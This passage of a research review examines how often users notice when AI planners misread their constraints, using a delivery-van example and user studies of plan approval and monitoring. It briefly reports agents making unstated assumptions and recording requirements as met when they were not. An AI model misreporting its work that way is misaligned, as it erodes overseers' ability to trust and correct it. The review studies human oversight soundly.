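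When sensitivity is low, the researchers also need to know why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a search for cues, which must be available before a person can notice and interpret them. In the van example, the display may leave out the finishing time, the volunteer may not look at it, or they may see 5:40 and assume it includes a lunch break. Only the first problem is sure to require a change to the display's content.

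### Predicting, choosing and explaining

Researchers can also test what users believe about the rules, for example by asking them to predict what the planner will do in a new case. After a volunteer has seen several quiet days, researchers could ask, "Tomorrow there are more parcels than the van can deliver by five. What will the software do?" If the deadline is missing from the encoding, the right answer is that the software will plan a late finish. A volunteer who expects the message "no plan found" has not noticed the omission. This test can reveal a misunderstanding before the misreading affects a plan. It should also include cases with a correct encoding, because some people may expect software to ignore deadlines.

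Siu and colleagues used a demanding version of this test. Their 62 participants read a set of rules for robots playing capture the flag, then chose one of three answers: every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey the rules. They also rated their confidence. The answer "some would lose" corresponds to a misread constraint that still allows good plans.

Success at prediction may not carry over to ordinary use, because being asked to predict makes people think about the system. In a separate experiment, Buçinca and colleagues asked people to predict the AI's answer instead of judging the food themselves. These participants trusted and preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who judged the food themselves had the opposite preference.

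In another test, users see two readings side by side and choose the one they meant. Siu and colleagues suggest this format for checking rules because people tend to approve a single set of rules whether or not it is right. When users must choose between two options, this tendency no longer favours the wrong one. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, the expected share of correct choices between a sound plan and a faulty one is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a percentage. This gives 77% for interface A and 71% for B. However, showing two plans side by side also draws attention to the difference between them, so good results would show that people can choose between readings, but not that they would notice a misreading without help.

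Researchers can also ask users to explain a rule in their own words, but the answer may only repeat the rule's wording. Greenman and colleagues note that an answer like "Red is on until Green is on" doesn't show whether the person thinks the red light must go off when the green one comes on. So they also showed people sequences of events and asked whether each one satisfied the rule.

Multiple-choice questions can identify misunderstandings if each wrong answer corresponds to a particular misunderstanding. Greenman and colleagues describe a child who reads × as a plus sign and answers 7 to 4 × 3. For the van, the question could be "What must have happened by five?", with the last collection, the last delivery and the return to the depot as options. A wrong choice can still be a slip, so Greenman and colleagues had 11 students talk through their reasoning. Such sessions help explain errors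 but shouldn't be used to measure the hit rate, because thinking aloud may make people try harder, as Buçinca and colleagues observed.

### What can distort the results

Assigning constraints makes a study easier to run, but participants then have to check a plan against someone else's wishes. They may forget a rule they would remember at work, or do unusually well because the list is in front of them. They also can't draw on unstated knowledge, such as which parcel is frozen. Researchers can instead hold two sessions, with participants writing down constraints for a real task in the first. Researchers then prepare the encodings, and participants judge the plans a few days later. The tasks will differ from person to person, so the study needs more people.

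Seeded errors can be too obvious. If a five o'clock deadline is changed to a midnight return, almost everyone will notice, and all the interfaces will look equally good. Ghosh and colleagues designed errors that an AI could plausibly make by misinterpreting a task. Collecting real mistakes from current translation software would be even better. A small pilot study can show whether people catch nearly all of the errors or almost none.

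The share of faulty plans also affects how people judge them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people who label data miss fewer of the cases they are looking for, and raise more false alarms, as those cases become more common. In one of its studies, individuals missed more than half of the cases when only 10% of the items were positive. A test in which half of the plans are faulty will therefore probably overstate both the hit rate and the false alarm rate to expect when 5% are faulty.

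Testing users when only 5% of plans are faulty takes many trials, because 20 faulty plans would require 380 sound ones. Researchers can spread the plans over many participants, as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. A planning study could give 200 people 20 plans each, one of them faulty, though researchers would learn little about any one person's sensitivity.

People also improve with practice. In Benk and Miller's experiment, participants did ten trials with feedback and ten without, and sensitivity was higher in the second set under every condition. Someone who has caught one seeded error may also start looking for more. Withholding feedback makes the test more like ordinary use. Randomising the task order, as He and colleagues did with their six everyday tasks, keeps practice from favouring particular tasks. If participants try both interfaces, half should start with each. Results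 for the first faulty plan are also worth reporting separately, since that is when participants are least likely to suspect an error.

Small samples are a bigger problem for sensitivity than for bias. In the invented example, the difference in bias between A and B is 0.90 with a standard error of about 0.31, so it is unlikely to be chance. The difference in sensitivity is 0.25 with a standard error of about 0.63, which is compatible with B being better. Researchers would need about 1,000 faulty and 1,000 sound judgements for each interface to have an 80% chance of detecting a true sensitivity difference of 0.25. If each person judges eight plans of each kind, that means about 125 people per interface. The calculation treats every judgement as independent, so the real number is probably higher.

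Finally, participants usually lose nothing if the van is late. Paying them for accuracy helps a little. Siu and colleagues paid $0.67 for each correct answer and a further $25 for the highest score, but they point out that mistakes at work bring losses instead of missed bonuses. Researchers could give participants a sum at the start and deduct money for errors. They should deduct more for a missed fault than for a false alarm, ideally in the same proportion as in real use, because the deductions will influence how readily people flag a plan. Even so, losing a few dollars doesn't reproduce the consequences of a real mistake, such as having to explain to a school why its parcel never came.

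### What simulated users can test

Recruiting hundreds of people is slow, so researchers often have a language model play the user. The model receives a written set of wishes, exchanges messages with the system and evaluates the result. This is a good way to test whether the software handles corrections properly, such as when a user restores the rule "back by five" and the system has to encode it. It can also expose faults in the study itself, such as a seeded error that the display doesn't show.

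Simulation also makes it easy to vary conditions. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check AI-written drafts against company accounts. Its instructions counted a look-up as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours, and checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The model checked more as the stated rate rose. Running the same test with people at many error rates would take months. But as *Counting the Bandages* acknowledges, the results are not direct evidence about people.

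*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones in conversations with a customer-service agent. In the study, 451 people and 31 language models acted as customers in the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative, gave more information at the start and pushed back less. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated users. GPT-5.1 also rated the conversations higher than people did.

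Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that an agent's measured success also depends on which model simulates the customer. The same agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When GPT-4o simulated the customer, results differed from those with real users by an average of 12 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

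Newer models may imitate people better, but Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably more realistic. Neither study tested whether users notice a misread constraint, but the differences they found would matter especially in such a test. A simulated volunteer has the constraints in its instructions, doesn't get bored checking a route with forty stops, and has no unstated knowledge of frozen food. Simulated users also rarely push back, which makes them poor substitutes for people who are supposed to object when the planner gets a constraint wrong.

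Simulated users may also miss different kinds of errors than real users do. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that language models checking clinical notes are especially prone to overlooking omissions. The paper also cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as factual errors. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough. Still, a test with simulated users could rank dropped constraints as the hardest misreading to notice when real users find another kind harder.

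Zhou and colleagues recommend testing widely with simulators, then having people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the simulators' ranking holds. For the van, simulated users could try ten versions of the preview before people test three. One of the three should be a version that did badly in simulation, since the simulated users may have rejected the preview that works best for people.

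## How often users notice: results of the experiments

The experiments closest to the van volunteer's situation each test one part of it: reading rules, approving a plan, watching software carry the plan out, or checking the finished work. Where researchers scored sound and faulty items separately, people generally did worse on the faulty ones. The size of the gap varies a lot and seems to depend mostly on what the fault was and whether people had a realistic way to find it.

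### Reading a set of rules

Siu and colleagues tested whether people can tell if every plan that obeys a set of rules does what they want, a question that applies to any encoding. Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a capture-the-flag game, each with a set of rules, and decided whether the rules guaranteed a win, allowed a loss or ruled out every plan.

On average, participants judged 13.6 of the 30 rule sets correctly, or 45%. Random guessing among the three answers would give about 10. But half of the rule sets guaranteed a win, so someone who approved all 30 without reading them would average 15, more than the participants did.

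Participants tended to say that the rules guaranteed a win. They were right more often than not when the rules did guarantee one, but wrong more often than not when the rules allowed a loss, and both effects were large. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan that fitted the rules and stopped there, although the question was about all the plans that fitted.

The van volunteer could take the same shortcut by picturing one quiet afternoon that obeys the rules. To find a missing deadline, the volunteer would have to picture a day that obeys the rules but still goes wrong, and a distinguishing example provides one.

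Participants saw the rules as formulas, as decision trees, or as indented English text with every symbol translated. Neither the format nor the complexity of the rules, which ranged from 17 to 49 symbols, made a significant difference to accuracy. This suggests that read-backs that translate a formula phrase by phrase may not help users more than the formula itself. A fluent summary might work better, but Siu and colleagues did not test one.

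Participants were only very slightly more confident in their correct answers than in their wrong ones. The 13 people who knew formal methods well tended to score higher, but they were very confident whether they were right or wrong. A planning system therefore can't rely on users' stated confidence to decide which approvals need a second look.

The 45% figure won't apply directly to a delivery round, because the game and the task were new to everyone and the participants had no wishes of their own to compare the rules with. Siu and colleagues also warn against applying their numbers directly to real robots. But they had good reason to run the test. They had looked at 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described rules in temporal logic as easy for people to interpret, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its authors.

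### Misunderstanding a single rule

Some errors start with a single operator. Greenman and colleagues began their research after two of them attended a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while briefly introducing linear temporal logic. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed it, although some of the audience knew the logic. The team then tested students taking a logic course and researchers who had met the logic before.

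| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a sequence of events obeys a formula | 12% | 3% | 14% |
| Explain a formula in English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

The second and third rows give the share of wrong answers, while the first counts only answers that revealed a recognisable misconception, so it may leave out some slips. Yes-or-no questions are also easier to guess. Even so, the results support showing users example days, because people were much better at saying whether a particular sequence obeyed a rule than at writing the rule.

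Several of the misunderstandings could remain even when the read-back was accurate. Some participants thought the second half of an "if-then" rule described the next moment instead of the same one. A volunteer who reads "If it is five o'clock, the van is at the depot" this way would expect the van to get there just after five.

Other participants assumed that the condition in a conditional rule would be met. One formula required that whenever a red light is on, it goes off at the next moment and comes back on at the moment after that. Several people wrote that the light blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also obeys the rule. Similarly, "Whenever the van has frozen food on board, it delivers that first" doesn't mean that the van will collect any frozen food. Greenman and colleagues think people might have avoided this error if they had also been required to give one sequence that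 obeys the rule and one that breaks it.

Siu and colleagues later reanalysed the yes-or-no answers and found signs of the same tendency to approve. Participants had more trouble with sequences that broke a formula than with those that obeyed it. Everyone in these tests had some training in the logic, so the results are weak evidence of how complete beginners would do.

### Approving a plan

Plans in ordinary English should be easier to judge than formulas. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He et al.) gave 248 people recruited online six everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and booking flights. GPT-3.5, now several generations old, wrote a plan for each task and then carried it out in a simulated environment. One group could edit the plans, another could supervise the execution and correct each action, a third could do both, and a fourth could do neither.

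Three of the six plans were flawed. Among the 127 people who could not edit the plans, only 3% to 21% distrusted a given flawed plan, depending on the task and the group, with an average of 13%. The same people also distrusted the three sound plans 13% of the time on average. Because they were no more suspicious of the flawed plans than of the sound ones, their sensitivity, in signal detection terms, was about zero. Reluctance to object may therefore not be the only reason they distrusted so few of the flawed plans.

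The nature of the flaws explains much of this result:

- **Currency exchange.** The plan put two transactions into one step. The software could perform only one action per step, so it never made the second transaction.
- **Credit card payment.** The plan lacked a step to look up the full number of the card, for which the user had given only the last five digits.
- **Television repair.** The plan ended with an extra step, notifying the user, that matched none of the actions the software could perform.

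None of the faults in these plans was a misunderstanding of the user's request. Participants had to remember a rule from the tutorial about the format of plans to find the fault in the first one. The currency plan names both transactions, so a person who compared it with the request would have found nothing missing. The study therefore shows that people rarely spot faults that depend on how software turns a plan into actions. They might be better at spotting a plan that contradicts their request, such as one that schedules a delivery for 5:40 when they asked for 5:00.

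Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered average quality over all six tasks, from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7 on a five-point scale. On the currency task, editing raised average quality, but only from 2.0 to between 2.3 and 2.4. On the three tasks that started with a perfect plan, it lowered average quality. The drop was largest on the alarm task, where correct outcomes fell from about 92% to about 78%.

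Editing also made the work more demanding and left people less confident in the plans, but it did not make their trust more accurate. One participant found the planning very challenging and wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

### Watching the work and seeing the result

People may notice a fault more easily once they see its effects. In the currency task, the software skipped the second of the two requested transactions for everyone who could not edit the plan. About 16% of these people had distrusted the plan, but 46% distrusted the execution. This increase gives some support to previews that show consequences, such as the time the van gets back, as well as steps. Still, more than half of this group trusted the faulty execution.

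The study's closest case to a broken constraint is a week-long trip to Japan with a list of sights, a date for one of them and a limit on hotel prices. The plan was sound, but when the software carried it out, it usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Only 3% to 6% of the trips came out right without supervision, compared with 22% to 23% when people could check and correct each action. More than three-quarters of the supervised trips still went wrong, though some of those people may have noticed the problem and failed to fix it.

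Users may miss an error while the software is running because they expect the software to correct it. This happened in five trials of an early study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), where participants said they had expected the agent to correct itself later because it was still working. A volunteer who watches the simulated van collect parcel B with parcel A still on board could make the same assumption. However, a previewed plan is already complete, so the problem will be fixed only if a later step in the plan fixes it.

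Participants in that study typically began by comparing the final screen with the result they expected. If the screen looked wrong, they went back to find the faulty step. This saves time, but it misses errors when the result looks right, as it would on one of the van's quiet days.

*Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should take part in decisions as the software makes them, instead of reviewing finished work. Its spreadsheet agent, PISTA, pauses whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a choice that affects later steps. The user sees an explanation, the formula and the cells involved, and can correct that step before the next one begins. Sixteen people tried both PISTA and an ordinary agent, and the paper reports that the participants caught errors that a later review would have missed.

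This is plausible, because a wrong formula is easier to see before ten other formulas depend on it. It is hard to prove by having the same people use both systems, since someone who has followed every step can't then review the same spreadsheet as if it were new. The trip to Japan also shows that taking part doesn't guarantee noticing errors. Frequent pauses have a drawback too, since Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

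Conditions that the user never mentioned are especially easy to miss. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology firm use Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser, to run three tasks at once. In one task, the agent had to calculate how much a family of four would save on four visits to the Seattle Aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets.

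Ten of the 12 answers were wrong. In six cases, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but none of them reached the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, although residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent had prompted them and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment. As with the frozen food in the van, the request doesn't mention the residents' price, and the answer looks complete without it.

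Some people noticed a problem but chose not to correct it. One participant saw that the agent had found only five of six recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Another saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Researchers who counted only corrections would record both as failures to notice, although the first person may have cared less about completeness than the request suggested.

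### Prompts that make people examine a plan

In an early test with eight people, Sabouri and colleagues found that participants were often unsure what to question, and all of them wanted something like a second reviewer. A system can respond by asking a question the user must answer before approving the plan. Designers call this a cognitive forcing function.

Ghosh and colleagues tested two such questions in their study of AI-written plans for writing tasks. Of the five plans, one had a wrong step, one lacked an essential step, one included irrelevant steps and two were sound. The participants fell into four groups:

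- The "assumptions" group picked a step of the plan and said what the AI must have assumed in choosing it. They could select an answer from a list or write their own.
- The "what if" group picked the step they considered most critical and thought through what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both questions.
- A control group answered neither.

Everyone then wrote feedback on the plan and draft, and the researchers checked whether the feedback identified the error. This test was strict because a vague feeling that something was wrong did not count.

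The assumptions group accepted the fewest faulty plans and the "what if" group accepted the most. The difference was small but significant (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the control group, which was asked no question. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance (accepting faulty AI output), but their main comparison shows only that it worked better than the "what if" question.

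A further analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, conflicts with the main results. It puts accuracy at 33% for the assumptions group, 52% for the control group and 58% for the "what if" group, which reverses the original order, and it shows people doing better, not worse, on the tasks with errors. The most likely explanation is that the analysis counted wrong answers as successes. In that case the real figures would be 67%, 48% and 42%, which would favour the assumptions question. But while one test comparing the assumptions group with the control group gives p = 0.002, another, which corrects for the number of comparisons, gives p = 0.33. The assumptions question is promising, but its benefit over no prompt isn't established.

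Asking users these questions seems to add little to their workload. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, although people found the assumptions question significantly less demanding than the two questions together. They rated the pair as more helpful than either question alone, but it did not significantly reduce the number of faulty plans they accepted. The difference in helpfulness between the two individual questions was not significant, although Ghosh and colleagues write that users found the "what if" question more helpful than the assumptions question. Of 12 other people who tried both in interviews, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the "what if" question.

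In the interviews, only four of the 12 people read the plan first, while five went straight to the draft and three used the plan mainly for reference. The questions often sent them back to steps and source documents they had skipped, which suggests how a prompt might help. One person was unsure where to start checking and had skimmed the draft, but then returned to a step and realised that the AI had assumed it had information the task didn't provide.

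For the van, a prompt could highlight the last collection at 4:40 and show the question "What does this step assume about 'finish by five'?" The options would be the last collection, the last delivery and the return to the depot. This could reveal that the software has applied the deadline to the wrong event. If the software has dropped the deadline altogether, no step reflects it, so the question should start from the request, as in "Which part of this plan makes sure that the van finishes by five?" Both versions are untested.

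A system can also list the assumptions itself. In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues showed 12 technology employees, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, answers that Magentic-UI had already produced. They compared three summaries of the agent's work, which they had prepared by hand:

| Summary | Correct verdicts on wrong answers | Correct verdicts on right answers | Average time per answer |
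|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's steps | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Text with links to the evidence | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Checklist of requirements, with a list of assumptions | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but each summary came with different questions, so some of its lead could be due to easier questions. For some answers, the researchers also accepted "insufficient information" as a correct verdict.

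The participants' reasons are more informative than the scores. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. This is a particular risk when a plan is shown as a list of steps, because "Collect, deliver, collect, deliver, return to depot" looks reasonable even if the van returns too late, at 5:40.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new interface around the requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 participants. People found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. This could make the new interface worse than the old display for a volunteer, since someone who feels sure has no reason to phone the driver.

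This result is less encouraging than Ghosh and colleagues' findings about assumptions. This may be because their participants had to work out or choose an assumption themselves, while Magentic-UI's users could read a finished list and move on. The tasks and participants were also very different, so this is only a guess.

A checklist can also be wrong. In the second study, the researchers ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if it had not been. They did this to imitate a real system, which would usually have only the agent's record to work from.

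### Why the results differ

The four studies that scored judgements of rules, plans or answers used quite different tests:

| Study | Participants | What they judged | What counted as noticing | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siu and colleagues | 62 people, from the general public and research groups | Whether rules guaranteed a win | Choosing the right one of three answers | Half |
| He and colleagues | 248 people recruited online | Plans for everyday tasks | Saying that they did not trust the plan | 3 of 6 |
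| Ghosh and colleagues | 214 people recruited online | Plans and drafts for writing tasks | Identifying the error in written feedback | 3 of 5 |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, second study | 12 technology employees | An agent's finished answers | Not accepting a wrong answer | 2 of 3 |

The biggest difference between the experiments is probably whether people could find the fault using the information in front of them. Magentic-UI's users had screenshots with the relevant passages highlighted, and they caught between 39% and 65% of the wrong answers. Participants in the study by He and colleagues needed to know how the software would process each step, and they distrusted 13% of the flawed plans. If a plan shows its finish time next to the user's deadline, a late finish should be easier to find than either kind of fault.

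The scoring matters too. The 13% may include people who had not found the flaw, because someone can say "I don't trust this plan" out of a general unease about letting software handle money. Ghosh and colleagues would probably have counted more people as noticing if they had used the same question.

A volunteer with a van to send out may well miss more faults than the participants in these four studies did. Magentic-UI's users spent more than six minutes on each answer, including time spent thinking aloud, while the volunteer may spend one minute on the whole day's plan. Participants in all four studies also knew that their job was to judge the material, and at least half of it was faulty.

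Newer models could change the results in either direction. Ghosh and colleagues used plans from GPT-4o, and He and colleagues used plans from GPT-3.5, both far behind current systems. A better model makes fewer mistakes, so each approval is more likely to be correct. But when mistakes are rarer and plans are more polished, users get less practice at finding mistakes and have less reason to look for them.

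None of these experiments measured how many people noticed when a constraint they had stated themselves was encoded wrongly. The closest case to a dropped constraint is the missing step in one of Ghosh and colleagues' plans. But a reader who knows how to do the task may notice a missing step, because it leaves a gap in the method. A van plan made without a deadline has no such gap, because every parcel is still collected and delivered.

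The studies also don't compare the main kinds of check (read-backs, distinguishing examples and previews) on the same misread constraint. The SHRIMP study compared versions of a preview, but it measured task success instead of missed faults. We therefore can't tell from this evidence which check would catch the most errors for the least effort.

None of these four studies followed people through weeks of ordinary use. Their participants saw a faulty item within a single session, whereas the volunteer may approve about fifty good plans before the missing deadline matters.
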